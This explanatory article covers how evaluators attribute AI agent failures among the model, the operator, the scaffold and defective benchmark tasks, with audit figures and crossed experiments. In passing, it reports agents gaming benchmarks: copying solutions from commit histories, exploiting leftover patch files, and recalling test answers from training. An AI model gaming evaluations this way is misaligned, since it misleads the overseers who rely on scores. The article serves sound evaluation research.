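# Attributing failures between the AI agent and the human operator in evaluations

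## What does it mean to say which part of an evaluation failed?

In evaluations of AI agents, failure attribution means identifying which part or parts of the evaluation, if changed, would have prevented a failure. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act, for example by reading files and running commands. Evaluators give the agent a task, such as repairing a bug or reproducing the results of a scientific paper, and score its work. A bad score can come from the model, but also from the request a person wrote, the software that determined what the model saw and when it had to stop, or the tests used for scoring. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, drew on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

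### One failed run

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, includes a sample coding task in which an agent must fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. The run described here is an invented attempt at that task.

It begins with the operator, the person who instructs the agent, supplies context, answers its questions and checks its work. The operator writes "fix the bug that lets people log in with an empty password". That sentence is the task specification, the written statement of what the agent has to achieve. (On many benchmarks nobody sits at the keyboard. The author of the task wrote the specification once, perhaps years ago, and every agent gets the same text.)

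The text goes to the scaffold, which many sources call the harness. This is the software that gives the model its context, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. It assembles an input from the specification, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps a listing of the repository. The model, meaning the trained language model without any surrounding software, responds with text, some of which may propose an action such as opening a file. The model cannot open the file itself. The scaffold checks the proposal against its permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the next input. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write an agent as $H_h[M_m]$, scaffold $h$ wrapped around model $m$. At step $t$, the model's proposal $y_t$ comes from $M_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ is whatever the scaffold included. So a model that seems to have ignored a file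 may never have received it.

The agent's actions change the test environment, which consists of a copy of the repository, the installed libraries, databases and network access. When the agent stops, the grader (the tests, rubric or judge that decides whether a run succeeded) checks the result. In Anthropic's sample, the grader runs one test with an empty password and another with a null (missing) password. The evaluator also keeps a step-by-step record of the run, called a transcript or, in many sources, a trajectory.

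The run could fail because the agent's patch rejects empty passwords but still accepts null ones, which the operator never mentioned. The model may have fallen short, since a careful engineer might have covered null passwords anyway. The scaffold may have hit its step limit just as the model was about to look for other ways in. Or the grader may be testing something the specification never required. That would be a task defect, a fault in the specification, grader or test environment that can fail a correct solution or make success impossible. Anthropic describes a clearer example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked one particular location, so an agent could fail "through no fault of its own".

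### The but-for test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as the dominant test of factual cause in tort and criminal law. Under this test, a defendant's act is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Similarly, a part of an evaluation is a cause of the failure if changing that part alone would have turned failure into success. To check each part, an evaluator could rewrite the request to mention null passwords and run the agent again, then restore the original request and try another model, then restore the original model and try a longer step limit.

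Some researchers apply the test to single steps of a run instead of whole parts. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace one step, keep everything before it and re-execute everything after it. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of several replacements makes the run pass. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to judge the steps from the record and adds the condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that point.

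Some such condition is necessary because the test has no answer until somebody specifies what the part changes into. If the replacement is an imaginary model that never errs, nearly every failure on a sound task is attributed to the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, restricts the formal definition of a cause so that an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In an evaluation, a reasonable alternative might be another model on sale that month, or the request a competent engineer would have written. Halpern also points out that a factor can be identified as a cause only if the analyst has included it as a variable. A benchmark that gives every agent the same fixed text has no variable for the operator, so its results cannot show that operators matter, however much they do in ordinary use.

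Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent solves a task half of the time, a failed run repeated with nothing changed will succeed half of the time, and three repeats will include at least one success seven times in eight. A single success after changing one part is therefore weak evidence that the part caused the failure. Comparing success rates over many runs with and without the change gives better evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does something like this for steps, resampling a step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that evaluators have to run such comparisons, because they cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

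### When several parts pass the test, or none

In Halpern's running example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and a forest burns. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, removing either one prevents the fire, so each passes the but-for test. If either one is enough, removing one leaves the other, so neither passes, even though something clearly started the fire.

In some failed runs, either of two repairs would be enough, and in others both are needed. Suppose the null-password test fails because the operator didn't mention null passwords and the model did not think of them unprompted. Either a fuller request or a more thorough model would have made the run succeed, so an evaluator who checks each repair will find two causes but no way to rank them. Now suppose the operator didn't mention null passwords and the test environment also lacks a library the login code needs,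 so every test crashes. The run will still fail if the evaluator only fixes the request or only installs the library. An evaluator who tries one repair at a time will therefore conclude that neither part matters.

Halpern measures the degree of responsibility in these cases as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the part in question. When either repair alone would be enough, the operator's request and the model each get 1. When the library is also missing, one other repair has to come first, so the request and the environment each get 1/2. These numbers are not shares of the failure, since in the first case they add up to 2.

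*Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account by the software vendor Arize, describes a real case, encountered by an Anthropic engineer, in which either repair would have helped. A newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer repaired the harness, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared. The difference in scores was real, but the comparison had suggested the wrong explanation for it.

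The but-for test can also miss a cause when one failure preempts another. Suppose the scaffold stops an agent at its step limit while the agent is halfway through a patch that would have failed anyway. The run would still have failed without the limit, so by the but-for test the limit is not a cause, even though it ended the run. Philosophers call this preemption. In their usual example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle an instant before Billy's equally accurate rock gets there. Halpern's fuller definition identifies Suzy's throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. By the same reasoning, the step limit is the cause because the bad patch never reached the grader. A developer would want to know about both problems, since the patch would still fail after the limit was fixed.

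### Splitting a gain between model and operators

The same difficulty appears in the arithmetic when an evaluation uses success rates instead of single runs. For example, a hypothetical firm might test an old model and a new one, each with both novice and expert operators.

| | Novice operators | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

This is a crossed design, an experiment that tests every combination of two or more parts. Going from the old model with novices to the new model with experts gains 35 points. How much of that is due to the model? With novices the new model adds 5 points, and with experts it adds 25. Expertise adds 10 points on the old model and 30 on the new one. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one part depends on which other part it works with:

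$$(75-45)-(50-40)=20 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting in the other direction gives the same result, $(75-50)-(45-40)=20$. Zhang and colleagues instead report how far each combination departs from the value predicted by its row and column averages. On that scale, every cell in this table differs from its predicted value by 5 points, up or down, so readers comparing papers need to check which figure each paper reports.

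Real interactions can be larger than the one in the invented example. On the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code, while Opus 4.5 scores 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The interaction is about 44 points, though each score comes from a single run.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together, gives one way to split the 35 points. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts can be introduced. If the model comes first, it adds 5 points and the experts then add 30. If the experts come first, they add 10 and the model then adds 25. The model's average is $(5+25)/2=15$ and the experts' is $(30+10)/2=20$. Each part's share equals what it adds by itself plus half of the interaction.

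Researchers also apply the rule to components within an agent. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports exact values for five scaffold components, which required testing all $2^5=32$ combinations. It also reports 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, just as the experts added 30 points with the new model and 10 with the old. In such cases, picking components one by one for their immediate gain is unreliable.

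But splitting the interaction equally is a convention. The 20 points appear only when experts use the new model, and the four success rates don't determine how much of that gain belongs to each. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole gain, treats interchangeable parts alike, gives nothing to a part that never changes the result, and adds up across tasks. Those requirements are sensible for dividing money, but a seller of the model could still correctly say that it adds 25 points for any customer who already employs experts, and a training company could say that expertise adds 30 for anyone who already has the model.

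The split also depends on how finely one divides the parts. Suppose expertise consists of writing better requests and checking the work better, and the extra 20 points appear only when an operator with both skills uses the new model. If the two skills and the model count as three separate parts, each gets a third of those 20 points, and the model's share falls from 15 points to about 11.7, even though the results are the same.

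Analysis of variance, the usual statistical tool for dividing observed variation among factors, does not solve this problem. Northcott, writing about its use in biology, argues that it is poorly suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. One reason is that if the firm had tested only experts, operator skill would not have varied, and the analysis would have attributed none of the variation in results to it.

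### Cause and fault

The discussion so far has covered what would have changed the result. Who should have acted differently is a separate question, and its answer can easily be different. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found several tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic notes that models lost marks for following the instructions and did better if they ignored the stated goal. Under the but-for test, a model that followed the instructions is a cause of its own failure, because it would have passed if it had ignored them. But few people would say the model should have done so, since whoever set up the grading made the mistake.

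The law makes a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between cause in fact, which the but-for test is meant to settle, and proximate or legal cause, which settles whether to hold someone liable for a harm their act contributed to. It is disputed whether the second question is one of policy or of fact. Halpern defines the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person knew or should have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient is fully responsible for the death in the causal sense, but may not be to blame if nobody could have known of the side effect. Similarly, an operator who reasonably thought leaving out null passwords had a one in ten chance of making the run fail has a degree of blame of 1/10, even if the omission turned out to be decisive.

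Such judgements depend largely on standards set in advance. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in an extreme, fatal crash. The belt counts as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard; otherwise, people blame the circumstances. In an evaluation, the closest thing to such a standard is the task specification, so fault is hard to assign when the specification is vague. Models also probably cannot be at fault in the way operators can. People who say "the model should have checked" usually mean that its developers should train it to check.

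### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know which part failed so they can repair it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. Buyers need to know because their own staff will use the agent. In the invented table, a firm of novices gains 5 points by buying the new model or 10 by training its people on the old one, and a headline score of 75% shows neither figure.

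When failures are used to train the next model, wrong attributions affect what it learns. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system that improves customer-service agents from their own failures, warns that training on misattributed cases would teach the model to work around a broken tool or a miscalibrated judge. The system therefore replays failures where feasible, varying the model, instructions and tools independently, and labels a case "unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause.

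People who judge whether a model is dangerous want to know what it could do with a good scaffold and a capable operator, so a failure caused by the scaffold or the grader makes the model look safer than it is. Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 78% when the scaffold changed. It then rose to 95% after grading errors were corrected and one impossible task was dropped, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard.

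## How often is the task at fault?

Errors in benchmarks other than CORE-Bench have also lowered scores. In 2026, auditors examined three widely used coding benchmarks and found that between a sixth and a third of the tasks had defects, although two of the benchmarks had already gone through extensive human review.

### Kinds of task defect

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 115 version upgrades of open-source software into coding tasks for *RoadmapBench*. They ran agents on every task before release, and experts sorted the failures into two groups. Model-side failures include designs that do not match the instructions, errors in the code, and errors that the agent noticed but did not fix before its turns ran out. Task-side defects include missing requirements, tests stricter than the instructions, broken environments and grading errors. The list leaves out tests that pass wrong code,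 probably because the experts sorted only failed runs.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from Python projects, with tests taken from the developers' own fixes. One task description leaves out requirements that the tests check. It reports only that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, misses one root of an equation, but the developers fixed three problems in the same change, and the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Real users also write unclear requests, but an agent can ask them questions.

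Another task from the same benchmark has tests that are stricter than its instructions. The task is to add type hints to the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention, so a patch that produces the right diagrams but gives the function another name fails with an import error. The categories of missing requirements and strict tests overlap, since an evaluator could repair either task by adding a sentence to the instructions or removing something from the tests.

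*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a task whose tests can pass wrong code. The agent must let people register for an internet forum with an invitation token and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

Environments can break after release even if nobody changes the task. The first version of Terminal-Bench asked agents to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its bot protections. Terminal-Bench (2025) acknowledged that a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

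The LessWrong audit also found a scoring error in a task from a project called flipt. The agent must implement an operator that returns true when a value is not in a list, but the tests require false when the number 3 is checked against a list that does not contain it. The flipt developers had made the same mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark still uses the tests from before the fix, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

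Two annotators working for Xu and colleagues independently labelled 40 transcripts as showing task-side defects or model-side failures. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, there is no category for failures caused by the scaffold, so an agent that runs out of turns while debugging counts as a model-side failure, even if a longer limit would have let it succeed.

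Of the 115 tasks, 45 needed repair, with an average of 3.1 rounds each. After the repairs, the share of tasks solved rose from 19.1% to 30.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 17.4% to 20.4% for GLM-5.1, and from 6.1% to 7.1% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 widened from 1.7 points to 10. A defect lowers a model's score only on tasks it would otherwise have solved, so the strongest model had the most to gain. Part of the widening may come from the acceptance rule, because Xu and colleagues finalised a task only when models of different strength received distinguishable scores on it.

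### What the audits found

Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received about three hours of human review, according to the LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken*. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found defects in 28 of them, using automated checks and a language model as judge. User reports contributed many of the fixes in the repaired version, 2.1. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released that version, it explained that outside resources for nine tasks had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight other tasks had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL.

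Across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, and no task remains unsolved in version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues calculated that, on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens (units of text) attributed to failed attempts had gone into work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such defects from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found material defects in 59.4% of these problems: 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests for functionality the task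 didn't mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. That is 82 problems, so the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16% if all the others were sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", but its current page, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed".

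For someone attributing failures, the higher figure is often the relevant one. As models improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures on the same benchmark. Suppose 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are impossible. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 55 tasks, and the impossible ones make up 18% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 14.5, and the impossible ones make up 69%.

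OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task by running code in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes defects among the other 445.

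Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, to do the whole audit. The agent reads a task's instructions, tests, environment files and reference solution, and in a second mode it also reads transcripts of other agents' attempts. Following a rubric, it judges whether five competent developers who saw only the instructions would mostly write solutions that the tests accept. A defect is major if no amount of expertise could make up for what the instructions leave out, or if the tests check for something different from what the instructions describe. It is minor if a competent developer could work out the expected solution with some effort, though others might reasonably choose an interpretation that the tests reject.

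The agent reported major defects in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor defects in another 15.1%. These rates are estimates, because human reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. An audit costs roughly 60 cents per task. The table compares the agent's counts, made without transcripts, with the other audits of the same three benchmarks.

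| Benchmark | Tasks | Defective, by the other audits | Automated audit: major | Automated audit: minor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 82 (16%) | 21 (4%) | 36 (7%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 200 to 249 (27–34%) | 85 (12%) | 142 (19%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 28 (31%) | 5 (6%) | 19 (21%) |

With minor defects included, the automated totals are 31% for SWE-Bench Pro and 27% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. These are close to the other audits' totals, although the audits may have flagged different tasks. Counting only major defects cuts both totals by more than half, so how often the task is at fault depends heavily on how much guesswork an evaluation may fairly require.

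### Why did rankings move in one audit and barely in another?

Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of their 19 agents changed little after repair (Spearman correlation 0.958). Wang and colleagues removed from two public leaderboards every task in which the audit that included transcripts had found a major or minor defect. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, one company's agent rose from 15th place to 7th, and another's fell from 5th to 13th.

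These results conflict less than they seem to. The two agents that moved eight places had started two points apart. After the removal, the agents in 4th to 15th place all scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, a difference of at most four tasks. The top three did not change. When systems are nearly tied, almost any change to the task set will reorder them, and so will chance. The top score on the leaderboard for the repaired version, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, is 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points.

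A high Spearman correlation also allows for more movement than one might think. If $d_i$ is the number of places agent $i$ moves and there are $n$ agents without ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With 19 agents and $\rho=0.958$, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, the same total as if twelve agents each moved two places.

Buchanan and colleagues also repaired the faulty tasks and kept them in the score, while Wang and colleagues deleted them, which removes successes as well as failures. If a share $f$ of the tasks is deleted, and a system passes a proportion $c$ of the tasks that remain and $p$ of those deleted, its score rises by $f(c-p)$. Systems that had passed many of the faulty tasks therefore gain least. On Terminal-Bench 2, the scaffolds ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, both running Opus 4.6, scored 81.8% and 74.7% before the deletion and 88.2% and 88.4%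 after it, so their whole seven-point gap came from the faulty tasks.

ForgeCode may have deserved that lead if it inferred what a vague instruction meant, since that is a useful ability, but not if it happened to choose the file name that a test expected. The scores alone don't show which happened. Deleting tasks with minor defects removes some evidence of real ability along with the noise. When Wang and colleagues deleted only tasks with major defects, most changes in rank on SWE-bench Verified shrank to two places or fewer, but there were still larger ones on Terminal-Bench 2.

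### Defects that raise scores

Repairs tend to raise scores, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found many defects that make agents look better than they are. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers two conditions that a sound benchmark must meet, along with how to report results. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

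τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes some airline tasks that are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed those tasks, which gave it a score of 38%, higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench tests agents' code for graphics processors, and its scores for correct code were 31 percentage points too high because its randomly generated test inputs covered too few cases.

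Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions during training, also raises scores, and strict tests increase its effect. On a task with an arbitrary hidden requirement, a model that can reproduce the answer from training will beat a more capable model that can't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it concluded that gains increasingly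 reflected exposure to it in training.

The published figures for SWE-Bench Pro imply something similar. If 34.1% of its tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, but the best model passed 80.3%. At least 14 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain some of this, but the engineers chose that as the main defect for only 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining five points or so must come from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Either the models guessed well, or they had access to the answers, or the engineers judged the tasks too harshly. Models had access to the answers in at least some cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions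 from the projects' commit histories.

Auditors who start from failures will tend to overlook tests that are too lenient. Such tests were the most common finding in the independent LessWrong audit, which sampled 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random.

### How to check a task

Evaluators can catch many of these defects before release. The order below puts the cheap checks first.

1. Run the reference solution in the exact environment that agents will use. It should pass, and the untouched starting code should fail. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the environment, the grader or the solution itself. Repeating the run every few weeks catches outside resources that have changed. A pass shows only that one solution works, however. The reference solution to the Pylint task passes because it contains the function name that the tests import.

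2. Run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero. This would have exposed the problem in τ-bench within minutes. Zhu and colleagues also warn about text-matching graders that accept a list of every possible answer, so an agent that produces such lists is worth trying too.

3. Compare the tests with the instructions in both directions. For each thing a test checks, find the sentence that requires it, and for each requirement, find a test that would fail if an agent ignored it. The first search finds hidden requirements, and the second finds tests that would pass incomplete work. Xu and colleagues reviewed their instructions from the viewpoint of a solver who knew nothing about the project, and ran the reference solution again after each repair.

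4. Run several agents of different strength and review the tasks that all of them fail. Some will simply be hard: OpenAI's engineers found no material defect in about 40% of the problems that o3 struggled with. Easy tasks that strong agents fail deserve a look as well, and so do hard ones that weak agents pass.

5. Read some of the passing runs. This is the most direct way to find lenient tests and leaked answers. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task had left patch files in the environment that let agents cheat.

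Large benchmarks have too many tasks for experts to read them all. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to use statistics on which models answer each question correctly to flag questions with unusual patterns for experts to read first. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed. The underlying paper, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), notes that grading faults take more work to find than bad wording or wrong answer keys, because reviewers have to read the models' answers as well as the question.

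Benchmark defects may go unfixed even after someone finds them. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* observes that benchmark builders want AI companies to adopt their work and are reluctant to advertise its flaws, while users want scores they can compare without keeping track of versions. The team's answer is to release frequent, numbered updates, as software developers do.

### Can language models find the defects?

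Wang and colleagues checked part of their automated audit against repairs that the Terminal-Bench maintainers had proposed independently. They extracted 21 defects from those repairs. With access to transcripts, their auditor had identified 14 of them, each with a cause that matched the repair.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests this ability. It uses defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released corrected versions. An agent receives the original task and gets credit only if it names the right cause of the defect. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, found 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on which of three sets of tasks it examined. Counting every correct verdict of "defective", whatever the stated reason, would have overstated detection by up to 54 points. An agent that calls a task defective for the wrong reason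 doesn't show maintainers what to repair, and may lead them to change a part that works.

Once GPT-5.4 could run the task's tests, it tended to blame its own code when its solution failed and to overlook faults in the benchmark. Gemini mostly avoided this error, and weaker models judging other agents' runs in *Verifying the Verifiers* made the opposite one, blaming the task too often. The models were useful for finding faults in a task's text but much less reliable with infrastructure, which still needed human expertise. That is a serious gap for agent benchmarks, since changed outside resources and tight resource budgets affected up to 17 of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed repair.

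## How much of a result belongs to the scaffold?

Even when the task is sound, a capable model can fail because of the software around it. Several teams ran crossed experiments in 2026 to measure this. Their results range from no detectable difference between scaffolds to a gap of 74 percentage points for the same model on the same tasks.

### What can go wrong at each step

Zhang and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into six functions, and a fault in any of them can sink a run.

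The scaffold turns raw results from the environment into text for the model. If a test command prints 5,000 lines and the scaffold keeps only the first 200, an error message at the end may never reach the model.

The scaffold also builds the context, which can grow too long. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, keeps the whole history, so a long run can produce more text than the model can take in. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that this ended 11 of 45 runs with the model Qwen3.8-27B. Most of those runs were on tasks that the model also failed in two other scaffolds, so the overflow probably prevented few successes.

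The scaffold also controls when the model continues, retries or stops. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes hit the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs on a set of 447 tasks ended at that limit. All but one of those runs failed.

A scaffold can carry out a model's action only if the response is in the right format. Zhang and colleagues looked for responses in which Kimi K2.7 stated in its reasoning that it would take an action, but output neither an action nor any visible text. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, 40.5% of the model's attempts in the Pi CLI scaffold had at least one such response, compared with none in the OpenCode scaffold. The model's average score was 12 out of 100 in Pi CLI and 70 in OpenCode. But the Pi CLI attempts without such a response scored barely higher than those with one, so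 something else must explain most of the gap.

Between steps, the scaffold updates its memory of the run. Claude Code and OpenCode automatically shorten the history when it grows long. If the shortened version leaves out an early request not to touch a certain file, that request is no longer in the model's input.

Finally, the scaffold enforces permissions and budgets and passes the result to the grader. On AgentSkillOS, where agents have to produce files, MiniMax M3 averaged 36 out of 100 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 37% of its runs there ended normally with a file in a place the task had specified, compared with 97% in OpenCode. The Codex CLI runs that did end this way averaged about 95.

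Readers often can't tell these faults from the model's own using the transcript alone. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a classification of coding agents based on their source code, says that researchers who compare transcripts from agents with different models cannot tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the model or the scaffold. It also notes that some scaffolds rely on the user to pick the relevant files, so the model doesn't have to do one of the hardest parts of the job.

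### Crossing four models with four scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues paired four models with four scaffolds and ran every task four times. Four of their six benchmarks cover all 16 pairings. The other two include images, which one of the models cannot process, so they cover 12. The experiment also included two agents with a fixed model and scaffold, and a harder version of one benchmark. In all, it produced 52,168 transcripts.

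Besides the usual task score, they report a valid completion rate (VCR). This is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. For $n$ tasks with $R$ runs each,

$$\text{VCR}=\frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}N_{i,r}V_{i,r}$$

where $N_{i,r}$ is 1 if run $r$ on task $i$ ended normally and $V_{i,r}$ is 1 if it left a result that the grader could use. Otherwise they are 0.

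One benchmark consists of the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an experienced developer at least an hour. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the task, with the valid completion rate in parentheses.

| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31 (99) | 32 (99) | 36 (94) | 36 (99) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31 (48) | 63 (95) | 52 (87) | 31 (71) |
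| Kimi K2.7 | 16 (26) | 49 (95) | 42 (96) | 11 (39) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 (81) | 22 (89) | 25 (92) | 27 (98) |

An evaluator who used only Codex CLI would conclude that DeepSeek's model is better than MiniMax M3, while one who used only OpenCode would conclude that MiniMax M3 solves almost twice as many tasks. DeepSeek's model completed nearly all its runs properly in every scaffold, and its success rate hardly changed. The success rates of MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 varied widely between scaffolds, and in some scaffolds many of their runs crashed, timed out or left no usable patch.

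Even among the runs that Kimi K2.7 completed, only about 27% succeeded in Codex CLI, compared with about half in OpenCode, so completion rates don't explain the whole difference. Its runs in Codex CLI also used a tenth as many tokens, which suggests that many stopped before the model had done much work.

Zhang and colleagues use valid completion rates to calculate their measure of interaction, which they call the interaction residual:

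$$\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-\bar v_{m}-\bar v_{h}+\bar v$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the rate for model $m$ in scaffold $h$, $\bar v_m$ is the model's average over all scaffolds, $\bar v_h$ is the scaffold's average over all models, and $\bar v$ is the overall average. Across the six benchmarks, Kimi K2.7 in Pi CLI completed 87.94% of its runs. Kimi K2.7 averaged 77.25% over the four scaffolds, Pi CLI averaged 81.01% over the three models that ran on every benchmark, and the overall average was 78.98%. So

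$$87.94-77.25-81.01+78.98\approx 8.7$$

This pairing's completion rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than the averages predict. But it scored 12 out of 100 on ClawMark, despite completing 99% of its runs there. A positive residual means that the model and scaffold run smoothly together, though they can still fail the tasks.

Averaging can also hide interactions. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI has an overall residual of 0.1 points because −17.6 on the SWE-bench tasks nearly cancels +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, a test of long tasks with many tools. A residual also depends on which other models are in the comparison. For Kimi K2.7 in Pi CLI on the SWE-bench tasks, it rises from 16.6 to 21.4 when DeepSeek's model is included, even though the runs for that pairing are the same.

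### The answer depends on the task

For LOCA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also split the variation among the 16 average scores into parts associated with the scaffold, the model and their interaction. The table includes the same calculation for two other benchmarks, based on their published scores.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench | 67% | 9% | 23% |
| SWE-bench (45 tasks) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
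| VitaBench | 3% | 86% | 11% |

All three rows use the same models and scaffolds. As with any analysis of variance, choosing different ones would change the shares, and some of the interaction is due to chance.

On LOCA-Bench, every model did best in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 solved 87% of tasks there, 24% in DeepAgents and 13% in Pi CLI. Many runs in the other scaffolds never finished. Kimi K2.7 made 300 attempts in each scaffold, and 120 to 251 of them ended in runtime errors, mostly timeouts, compared with 6 in Codex CLI. But DeepSeek's model completed at least 95% of its runs in every scaffold, and it solved 51% of tasks in Codex CLI and only 21% in DeepAgents. For that model, the scaffold must have affected the quality of the completed runs, perhaps through what it kept in the context.

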